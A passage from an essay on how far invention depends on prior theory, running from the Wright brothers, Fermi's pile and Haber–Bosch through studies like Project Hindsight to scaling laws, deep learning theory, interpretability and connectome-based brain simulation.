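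The Wright brothers almost stopped trusting their wind tunnel when it seemed to show more force on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to everyone else's measurements. To check, they fixed two plates to a weather vane at 80 degrees to each other, so that both stood at 40 degrees to the wind when the vane pointed straight into it. If the measurements were right, a small swing to 39 and 41 degrees would put more force on the plate at 39, which would push the vane further round until the plates stood at roughly 30 and 50 degrees, and this is what happened.

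The Wrights didn't know why a curved wing lifts, but they could measure how much each shape lifted, predict a glider's performance and trace a failure to a particular number. They therefore relied far less on trial and error with whole aircraft. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, which confirmed their tables of measurements.

The Wright brothers needed theory to design their propeller. They had hoped to borrow it from shipbuilders, but found that after a century of using propellers, marine engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers weren't in a position to run a long series of tests, so they treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and argued for months about the forces on it. Their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their rivals had achieved.

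### Control, and what came from birds

In the same lecture, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and said that inventors had already partly solved the first two. The remaining problem was control. Most designers tried to build machines that would right themselves, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V. The Wrights noticed that the forces that steadied such a machine in calm air upset it in gusty air. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights thought this could never work for a large machine, because gusts push harder on bigger wings while the pilot's weight stays the same.

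*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900) describes another method, which Wright said he had seen buzzards use. When a gust tips a buzzard, the bird twists its wingtips in opposite directions, so that the wind rolls it level. A pilot who could twist the wings would have a force that grew with the size of the machine and the strength of the wind.

The Wrights didn't get the rest from birds. In 1901 they found that the wing they had twisted to a steeper angle sometimes dropped instead of rising. The steeper angle increased its drag, so it slowed down and lost more lift than it had gained. A fixed upright tail made the problem worse. They solved it with a movable rudder, which no bird has, that worked together with the twisting. Even in 1905, two years after their first powered flights, their machine once turned up on one wing while circling and hit a tree.

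The Wright brothers left most of a bird's features out of their machine. It had no feathers and did not flap, and its two wings were set one above the other and braced with struts and wires like a bridge. Wilbur had seen that birds also balance by drawing in one wing, but he didn't copy that. He expected people to find it easier to match birds' knowledge and skill than to build machinery as good as nature's. He also thought watching could teach only so much. *The Wright Brothers* quotes him comparing learning to fly with learning to ride a difficult horse, where sitting on the fence is safer but most good riders learn by getting on.

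The brothers described their debt to birds differently. In 1941 Orville wrote that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned by watching birds. He compared it to learning a trick from a magician, whose movements make sense only after you know how the trick works. Wilbur's letter is better evidence because he wrote it before they had flown. But the two accounts are compatible if Wilbur noticed the twisting because he was already looking for a way to balance a machine.

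Birds gave engineers proof that flight was possible, a good example of a curved wing, and probably one method of control. They needed little else from birds because flight can be divided into problems that engineers can measure separately. For example, they can measure the lift of a metal wing a few inches long in a wooden wind tunnel. The analogy with flight is a good guide to another invention only if that invention can be divided in the same way.

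### The theory that arrived afterwards

Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia found the mathematical account of lift between 1902 and 1906. Air moves faster over a wing than under it. We can treat this as a steady stream past the wing plus a circulation around it, written Γ. The lift on each foot of wing is then

*ρV*Γ,

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *V* the speed of flight. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl added the boundary layer, a thin layer of air next to the surface that friction slows down. Outside it, designers can use the simple theory of a frictionless fluid. Inside it, they can find the drag which that theory left out, and the reason a wing suddenly loses lift when its angle is too steep: the layer comes away from the surface.

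Designers made little use of these theories until the First World War, when thousands of aeroplanes were already flying. The Wrights and almost everybody after them built thin wings because these performed best in small, slow wind tunnels. But friction matters less for a full-sized wing than for a small model. Around 1917, tests in a larger tunnel at Prandtl's laboratory in Göttingen showed that thick wings could lift more at steep angles. A thick wing also has room for a strong beam inside, so it needs fewer wires. This fits Mokyr's weaker claim well, because builders who could measure but didn't understand how their measurements changed with size repeated the same mistake for more than a decade.

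### Engineering knowledge

The knowledge in the Wrights' tables falls between a complete theory and blind trial. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, argued that this is a separate kind of knowledge and not just applied science. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* gives an early example from his work, the Britannia Bridge. Without any new insight into nature, its builders learned things about metal structures that later helped people design aircraft.

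*What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) devotes a chapter to Vincenti's best-known case, the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. Theories of the propeller existed by then, but none was accurate enough for engineers to use in choosing a propeller for a particular aeroplane. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) explains that Durand and Lesley instead varied the features that define a blade's shape, the speed of the air and the speed of rotation, and measured the performance of each combination.

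This is called parameter variation, and it takes a little theory to make it work. The efficiency of a propeller of a given shape depends mainly on the ratio

*V*/(*nD*),

where *V* is the speed of the air, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. A model 3 feet across that turns three times as fast as a 9-foot propeller in the same wind has the same ratio, so a designer can use the model's results for the large one. Without this rule, Durand and Lesley would have had to test every size separately. With it, they could produce charts from which a designer could pick a propeller without knowing why it was the best.

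Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* ends with a "variation-selection model" of how engineering knowledge grows, in the tradition of Donald Campbell's argument about blind trials. The propeller tests involved variation and selection, but Durand and Lesley chose the variants to cover a range evenly. Unlike natural selection, they also kept a record of the bad variants, so designers could see how performance changed across the whole range.

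Vincenti's later talk, *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), described how engineers use experiments to find out how useful a theory is for design. A theory can be true but too hard to calculate with, or false but good enough within certain limits.

### Theory first

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more, and the process would produce enormous energy. He applied for a patent without knowing of any such element. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Within months, other physicists found that each split releases more than two neutrons on average. On 2 December 1942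 Enrico Fermi's team started a chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago.

It is hard to imagine anybody building a nuclear reactor by tinkering. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After *n* generations, one neutron has become *k*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *k* is 0.9, practically nothing is left after 100 generations. If *k* is 1.1, one neutron has become almost 14,000. A pile slightly too small or too impure therefore produces no useful energy, and a tinkerer would have no reason to make it bigger. In Avida, the digital evolution experiment, populations that were not rewarded for intermediate steps never evolved the hardest function. Fermi's team had theory to guide them instead of such rewards. They built about thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, measured *k* in each and calculated how large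 the real one had to be.

Theory alone was not enough to produce a nuclear chain reaction. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, but traces of boron in the graphite absorb them. The Americans discovered the boron problem and obtained purer graphite. German physicists knew the same theory but tested graphite that was not pure enough, judged graphite unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. They never achieved a chain reaction.

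Radio also began with theory. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell published equations for electricity and magnetism that implied waves could travel through space at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves between 1886 and 1888, using electric sparks. Without Maxwell's equations, probably nobody would have known what to look for in those sparks. By 1895 Guglielmo Marconi was sending signals over more than a mile.

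Marconi then went beyond the theory. Physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines and head off into space instead of following the curve of the Earth. Marconi tried to send a signal across the Atlantic anyway, and in December 1901 he reported that he had received one. Some historians doubt that he did, but long-distance radio soon worked beyond question. In 1902 Oliver Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly suggested that an electrified layer high in the atmosphere reflects the waves, and Edward Appleton confirmed this in the 1920s.

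A theory doesn't always lead quickly to an invention, either. Mokyr mentions a 1786 paper in which three leading French scientists established that the properties of steel depend on its carbon content. The paper had no immediate practical result, and one historian judged it incomprehensible to anyone who didn't already know how to make steel. Cheap steel arrived only in 1856, with Henry Bessemer's process.

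### Ammonia: a target from theory, a method from trials

Chemists wanted to make ammonia, the basis of artificial fertilizer, from the nitrogen in air. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen combine into two of ammonia. Thermodynamics, which had grown out of the study of steam engines, implies that high pressure favours ammonia because the reaction reduces the number of molecules, and that low temperature favours it because the reaction releases heat. At 500°C, about 0.1% of the gas becomes ammonia at normal pressure, and about 18% at 200 times that pressure. Fritz Haber used such calculations to choose his conditions, and by 1909 he had a small working apparatus.

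At low temperatures, the reaction that makes ammonia is too slow to be useful without a catalyst, a substance that speeds it up without being consumed. Thermodynamics can't be used to find one, because it covers where a reaction will end up and not how fast it gets there. Fritz Haber had used osmium, one of the rarest metals. To find an alternative, Alwin Mittasch and his assistants at the chemical company BASF tried about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 tests. An iron ore from Sweden did surprisingly well, and they worked out that its impurities were responsible. They settled on iron containing small amounts of oxides of other metals, and BASF opened a factory in 1913. Chemists did not establish in detail how the catalyst works until Gerhard Ertl's research in the 1970s and 1980s.

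Mittasch tested many variants and scored each, much like selection, but only within a small range of conditions chosen from theory. Someone who tested the same 2,500 substances at normal pressure would have found almost no ammonia, however good the catalyst, and might have concluded that the whole idea was wrong.

### What a list of inventions can prove

One exception is enough to refute the claim that a theory must always come before a device. Newcomen's engine came before thermodynamics, and the Wrights' aeroplane came before the theory of lift. But Newcomen could draw on fifty years of work on air pressure, and the Wrights had made some of the best measurements of wings in the world, so neither example shows that people can succeed knowing nothing.

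Cases like these can't show how often people succeed without a theory, because we remember them for having succeeded. Suppose 1,000 inventors try to build things they don't understand and five succeed, while 20 others have a good theory and five of them succeed. Theory made success fifty times as likely, but a history of invention would contain five devices of each kind, and a reader might conclude that theory makes no difference.

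Failed inventions are easy to forget because they left no working device for a historian to date. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of Mokyr's work, cites people who tried to build perpetual motion machines or turn other metals into gold, efforts that an adequate theory would have shown to be futile.

It can be hard for people working on a failing project to tell which kind it is. By 1900 the engineer Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 on a flying machine and given up, another machine funded by the French government had failed, and Lilienthal and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher had died in crashes. Wright and Wright recall that the public had come to class people who believed in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion, though birds were a good reason to think flight was possible. To measure how much understanding improves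 the odds of success, researchers would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, or give some inventors more knowledge than others and compare the results.

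## Measuring how much invention depends on understanding

Researchers have looked beyond famous inventions by tracing whole groups of devices back to the research behind them, counting links between patents and scientific papers, and watching people improve a device in a laboratory.

### Tracing weapons back to research

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the research it paid for had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and a transport aircraft. They looked for anything new since the previous model and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it, and documented 710 of them.

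Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, summarized the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning research with no practical aim, supplied 0.3%, or about two events.

Those figures come from an incomplete count. Each team had about three months per system, and Isenson estimated that a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many events. The percentages also give every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counts no more than a small improvement to a mine.

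Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also leaves out any knowledge that both designs used. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this. More than 90% of the contributors it had information on held degrees in science or engineering, and it concluded that undirected research was useful largely through what engineers had learned at university, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. It added that the project had not examined the role of basic science, although people often cite the project as if it had.

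Hindsight is better evidence about when engineers need knowledge. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II, happened after development of the weapon had begun. In at least three projects, including Lance, officials had received assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed, but the dates of the events show that it didn't. Designers had extrapolated from experience, and research began where the extrapolation proved too optimistic. So engineers can start a project without all the knowledge it needs, provided they can get the rest during development. But the teams looked only at research that someone had used, so they couldn't tell how often projects fail because engineers never get the missing knowledge.

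### How far back to look

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). The researchers followed some of these back to the nineteenth century. They classified about 70% of the key events as "nonmission" research, done without regard to any application, about 20% as research for a particular purpose, and about 10% as development. They concluded that all five innovations had originated in nonmission research.

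Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, for weapons designed in the 1950s and 1960s. It reported that directed basic research took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Hindsight therefore had little chance of finding that slower research. In TRACES, nonmission research was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

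We can estimate the effect by applying Hindsight's 20-year limit to the TRACES data. About 70% of the nonmission events, but only 38% of the purposeful research, happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Of every 100 events, the limit would therefore keep 21 of the 70 nonmission events and about 12 of the 20 purposeful ones. If it also kept all 10 development events, the nonmission share would fall from 70% to just under half.

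That is a large drop, but the figure is still far above 0.3%. The choice of subjects probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Hindsight studied improved versions of existing weapons while TRACES studied new kinds of inventions. The two studies also defined their categories differently, and the TRACES researchers had a lot of freedom to decide which events were important and how to classify them. Each agency's result supported its own way of spending money.

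Defenders of Hindsight reply that the events it counted were already becoming rare well before its search back in time reached the 20-year limit, so looking further back would have added little. That may be true of engineering work, which tends to come shortly before a weapon does, but it doesn't rule out an earlier wave of scientific research.

### What patents cite

Patents allow a much larger sample. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones published a study in *Science* of 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They measured how many citations separate a patent from the nearest article. As Clancy explains in *how useful is science*, a patent that cites an article directly has a distance of 1. One that cites no article, but cites a patent at distance 1, has a distance of 2, and so on.

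Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61% of patents connect to an earlier article through a chain of citations, and that 80% of articles cited at least once connect to a later patent. The chains were typically two to four citations long. Most patents therefore have a link to science, usually an indirect one.

An indirect link can mean very little. Suppose that every patent cites ten earlier ones and that one patent in a hundred cites an article, purely at random. Two steps back from any patent there are up to 110 others, and the chance that at least one of them cites an article is

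1 − 0.99<sup>110</sup>,

or 67%. In this imaginary world most patents connect to science although no inventor has learned anything from it. Real citations aren't random, but the example shows why the 61% can't be read as the share of inventions that needed science.

Even a direct citation doesn't prove dependence. Patent citations mainly mark out what the inventor can legally claim, and lawyers and examiners add some of them, so an inventor may never have read a paper that the patent cites. Citations also miss real dependence, since inventors don't cite Newton for the mechanics they learned at university. In 2013, Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen compared citations with a survey of American research managers and found that citations miss much of the knowledge that passes through private contacts and contracts.

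Many inventions also never receive a patent, yet much of the research relies on patent data. *Beyond Patents*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that 11 of the 15 articles most relevant to innovation that the journal *Management Science* had published since 2010 used patent analyses.

The more recent *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024) uses the distance measure to estimate the "science premium" of a patent, the extra private value that goes with relying on science. Clancy describes a study by Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer in which patents closer to science tended to be more valuable. This is evidence against the view, common in the technology industry, that valuable inventions come from applied engineering and from users, but it doesn't show that science caused the difference. Companies with more money may employ more scientists, who cite more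 papers, and may also be better at turning any invention into profit.

### Science as a map

In *Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson asked when science helps invention. They expected it to help most when the parts of an invention interact strongly, so that changing one part changes which version of the others is best.

Suppose a device has 20 parts, and each part comes in two versions. If the parts don't interact, an engineer can try the alternative version of each part separately and keep the better one, which takes about 20 tests. If the best version of every part depends on all the others, the engineer may have to try all 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million. Now suppose the engineer can use a theory to correctly identify the best versions of ten parts. This saves about ten tests if the parts don't interact, but if they all depend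 on one another, it reduces the number of combinations from about a million to 1,024.

Strong interaction between parts also makes failures hard to interpret. A design can perform badly because just one of its 20 parts is wrong, so someone going by results alone may abandon it. Fleming and Sorenson suggested that a theory helps inventors persist through such failures, as it did for Fermi's team when their early piles couldn't sustain a chain reaction.

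They tested this on about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow technical subclasses, which they treated as the parts. For each subclass *i*, they measured how easily it combines with others:

*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = (number of other subclasses it has appeared with) / (number of earlier patents in it).

The interdependence of a patent with *n* subclasses was then *n* divided by the sum of their *E*<sub>*i*</sub> values. If 100 earlier patents in a subclass combined it with 80 other subclasses, its *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.8, and a patent made from two such subclasses scores 1.25. If they combined it with only 5 other subclasses, its *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.05, and the patent scores 20.

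Fleming and Sorenson judged a patent's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Citing science brought little benefit when an invention's parts were easy to combine and a larger one when they were strongly interdependent. This fits their account of science as a map, which helps inventors more when the terrain is difficult.

The measure of interdependence is indirect, though. Inventors may rarely combine two technologies because they interact in difficult ways, or because different industries use them. Inventors who cite science may also be better at difficult problems for other reasons. The search argument doesn't depend on these data, and it gives a reason to expect the pattern, because a correct theory should help engineers more when they are less able to test parts separately.

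### Improving a wheel without a theory

A laboratory experiment can record everything people try, including what fails. In one published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi asked people to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions.

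Two properties of the wheel matter. The first is its moment of inertia, *I*, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin and falls as the weights move towards the centre. If the wheel is balanced, its acceleration down a slope of angle θ is

*g* sin θ / (1 + *I*/*mr*<sup>2</sup>),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *m* the wheel's mass and *r* the radius at which it rolls. The second is the centre of mass. An unbalanced wheel can get a better start if its extra weight begins in a position from which it falls forward. The two can conflict, because moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also increases its inertia.

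Derex and colleagues arranged people in 14 chains of five. Each person had five trials. The next person then saw the last two designs and their speeds. By the fifth person, the average wheel was nearly a fifth faster and close to the fastest the apparatus allowed.

To test understanding, the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. Some pairs differed in inertia and others in their centre of mass. People at the end of the chains did no better than people at the beginning, although they had much better wheels. The participants had improved the wheel by varying what they inherited and keeping what worked.

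In another 14 chains, each person also wrote a theory of the wheel for the next person. These chains produced neither faster wheels nor better overall understanding. Most theories covered only one of the two properties. People who inherited a theory about inertia learned more about inertia but less about the centre of mass, because the theory narrowed what they tried.

The experiment comes close to giving some inventors more knowledge than others, but that knowledge was other participants' guesses. It shows that people can improve a device without understanding it, and that a partial theory can mislead them. No group received a correct theory, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

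The problem was also easy. Four weights with 12 positions each give 12<sup>4</sup>, or 20,736, possible wheels, and neighbouring designs perform similarly. Moving the weights inwards achieves most of the possible improvement. Every wheel also rolls, so even a bad design earns a score that people can try to improve.

The result about understanding may not be general either. François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They argue that the ability to reason about physical causes is important for improving technology over generations. Their result doesn't settle whether better understanding or faster wheels came first, since people could understand more because they had inherited better wheels to learn from. But it means that the absence of learning in the original experiment isn't established.

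In 2022, Derex himself distinguished between refining a device that uses familiar natural effects and finding new effects to use. This distinction limits what the wheel experiment can show, because people sliding weights along spokes are only refining a device, and no amount of that would lead to an engine.

### What bowmakers know

Traditional tools are a harder test than laboratory experiments because people have improved them over many generations without written science. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood published interviews with bowmakers among the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania who hunt with powerful bows. Bow design involves several trade-offs, such as that a stiffer bow can shoot an arrow faster but is harder to draw.

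The bowmakers understood only some of these trade-offs. This fits neither the view that people work out such tools by reasoning nor the view that they only copy what succeeds. It also shows that someone can make a good bow without being able to explain all of it.

Interviews can miss what a craftsman knows how to do but can't put into words. They also measure what bowmakers know today, when they can copy a finished design. The people who first developed the bow may have understood more or less than today's bowmakers do.

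### Where the evidence agrees

The tracing studies, the patents and the wheel all suggest that people need less theory to refine a working design than to create a new kind of device. Hindsight studied weapons that were mostly refinements and found almost no recent undirected science behind them. TRACES studied new kinds of device and found a great deal of undirected science behind them. The wheel was a refinement that needed no correct theory. Fleming and Sorenson's work could explain the difference. Trial and error works well when people can change one part at a time and see an improvement, but a new kind of device often doesn't work at all until several parts are right together.

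The agreement is only rough, because the methods measure different things: research events, citations, and people's ability to predict which wheel will win. None of these studies measures how often people without a theory fail at something hard.

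## Whether AI needs a theory of intelligence first

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence by 2045, largely because computing power was growing so fast. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that this was unlikely because faster computers would also need better software, and writing it "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (alfin2200, 2011) reproduces the main passages from both sides.

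Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called a complexity brake: the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, summarizes their argument: engineers could get the software by understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he gave no measure of how far either brain science or AI had to go. Without one, slow progress doesn't show that the software will arrive after 2045.

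Kurzweil answered that the brain is simpler than it looks. Like Zador later, he reasoned that a genome is too small to specify every connection, so most of them must come from repeating a few patterns. He thought the cortex had about a billion similar units for recognizing patterns. But a genome can't produce a brain without a cell that can read it. Kurzweil agreed that engineers would need to study how neurons work and how the brain's modules connect. He and Allen disagreed mostly about how much understanding was necessary and how soon it would arrive.

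Allen was right that brain science would move slowly. Ganguli (2026) writes in *Daedalus* that we are still only beginning to understand how intelligence emerges from neurons. Yet engineers have built models that solve research-level mathematics problems, so those abilities did not require a science of human cognition first. Allen's claim that such a science must come first could still hold for abilities that machines lack.

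### Is machine learning alchemy?

Even if engineers don't need a theory of the mind, they might need a theory of their own methods. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, raised this in December 2017 when he accepted an award at NIPS, a leading AI conference, for a paper he wrote with Ben Recht. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he said that "machine learning has become alchemy", meaning that researchers relied on techniques that worked well but that nobody could explain. One was batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training.

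In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He said that engineering artefacts have almost always preceded their theory, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot.

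"Almost always" is too strong. Newcomen and the Wrights had a good deal of science to work with, radio followed Maxwell's equations, and Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anybody had built an electronic one. LeCun has a better example from his own field. He says researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years partly because nobody could prove that training them would converge, even though they often worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The shortage of data and the slow computers of the period probably contributed to the neglect too.

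Rahimi and Recht were asking for less theory than LeCun thought. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explains that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like those a physicist runs to find out why something happens, and that they didn't want researchers to invent less. He also describes how practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. A better training method may then do worse, because people have in effect selected networks that suit the old one. In two of the talk's examples, adding the same numbers in a different order made training produce a very different result.

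### What the builders of large models know

Sutton (2019) goes further than LeCun in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that building our understanding of a task into AI usually holds it back. This approach helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that uses more computation overtakes it. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical programs beat those with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says Go and computer vision later followed the same course.

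Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that engineers should build only search and learning methods that can find those contents. If he is right, Allen was asking for the wrong kind of knowledge, because an engineer would need to know how to make a machine learn but wouldn't need to know what it learns. Language models only partly fit Sutton's view, since he objects to their dependence on imitation.

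Brooks replied within days that people had contributed more to the success than Sutton acknowledged. He pointed to convolutional networks, which people designed to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton himself mentions convolution as one of the few ideas about vision that survived. If a picture has a million points and the next layer of the network has a million units, connecting every point to every unit takes a trillion parameters, whereas sliding one 3×3 filter across the picture takes nine. A small piece of understanding can therefore save an enormous amount of computation, provided it holds for nearly every picture.

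The builders of a large model know its design, its training data, the score that training is meant to improve and the rule that changes its parameters. They can also record every parameter at every step. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that nothing about the learning process is hidden and that such a model is hard to explain because it is complex. Even someone who knows the rule for each step can't predict from it alone what trillions of steps will produce.

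### Predicting error without explaining it

Developers can predict one result of training quite well. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to their errors:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. This kind of formula is called a scaling law.

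DeepMind already had a model named Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99.

The largest avoidable part comes from having too little data. A model with a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, could train on 1.4 trillion tokens for about the same computation, and its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94, allowing for rounding.

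So the smaller model should win. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

This is useful knowledge of the same kind as Durand and Lesley's propeller charts. The constants are also only measurements. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, they got noticeably different values, which predict losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but the gap is about half as large.

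The formula also leaves out most of what a user would want to know. A loss of 1.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.6% on geometric average, and 1.94 means about 14.4%. Nobody could tell from this small difference that Gopher would score 60% on a broad exam and Chinchilla almost 68%. OpenAI likewise predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but found some abilities harder to forecast. In one test, a model had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

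Nobody knows why the loss follows such a regular curve. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations, most of which attribute it to structure in the data, such as a few common patterns and many rare ones. No theory can reliably calculate α and β beforehand from the data and the network's design. Their values matter greatly in practice, since with β at 0.28, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about twelve times as much text.

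### The state of the theory

Simon and 13 co-authors believe that a theory of deep learning is on its way, but they write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science" and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. Because they have good reason to present their field favourably, their modest account of its present state is more credible than their forecast.

One of their examples shows how far the theory has got. Imagine a ball in a valley whose height is λ*x*<sup>2</sup>/2, where *x* is the distance from the bottom and λ measures how sharply the valley curves. One step of gradient descent with step size η moves the ball from *x* to

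(1 − ηλ)*x*.

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side, so the loss should keep growing. In real networks, when each step uses all the training data, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the loss keeps falling over time. Researchers discovered this by measurement. The simple theory gives the correct critical value but wrongly predicts that training will fail there.

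Theory has helped more with the choice of settings. Mathematicians studied networks with infinitely wide layers because these are easier to analyse. In the first version of this limit, the network's internal representations hardly change during training, so it learns no useful features of its own. The remedy was to divide the last layer's weights by the width instead of its square root, or by 10,000 instead of 100 for a layer of 10,000 units. This forces the rest of the network to change more to compensate. Extended to deep networks, the idea lets engineers find a good step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which saves many expensive trials, much as a rule about size and speed did for propeller designers.

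Some of what engineers have built also puzzles psychologists. Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning inspired by an AI phenomenon* describes models that learn best when they are far more complex than their data. Psychologists had long assumed that no system could learn this way, and that a learner with limited storage had to forget most details and keep the main themes. Some researchers now want to find out whether people also learn this way. This follows the order LeCun described, in which engineers build a device first and theorists then try to explain it.

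Interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the answer, another determined that its last digit is 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. So a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, and researchers can sometimes detect the error. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

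Simon and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgment than on mathematical laws. They say its researchers have split into a group that still hopes to explain trained networks fully and a group that mostly wants tools for particular problems. Neither group has a method that would let an engineer directly determine what a large model will do.

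### Copying a brain without understanding it

Brain emulation seems to offer another way to avoid needing a theory, since an engineer might copy what works without knowing why. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. Allen and Greaves disagreed and compared the problem to simulating a bird in flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses. Besides a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy, the programmer would need to know how the parts work together.

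Research on the worm C. elegans supports Allen and Greaves's view. Biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet used that wiring diagram to build a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

Research on fruit flies is more encouraging. In October 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted chemical messenger determines whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

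When Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. Experiments on living flies largely confirmed the simulation's predictions about which other neurons would take part. The simulation also did well on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. But both circuits are short pathways from a sensation to a movement, and the simulation doesn't reproduce the full behavior of a fly. It leaves out hormones, direct electrical contacts between neurons and learning, and its neurons are silent until stimulated.

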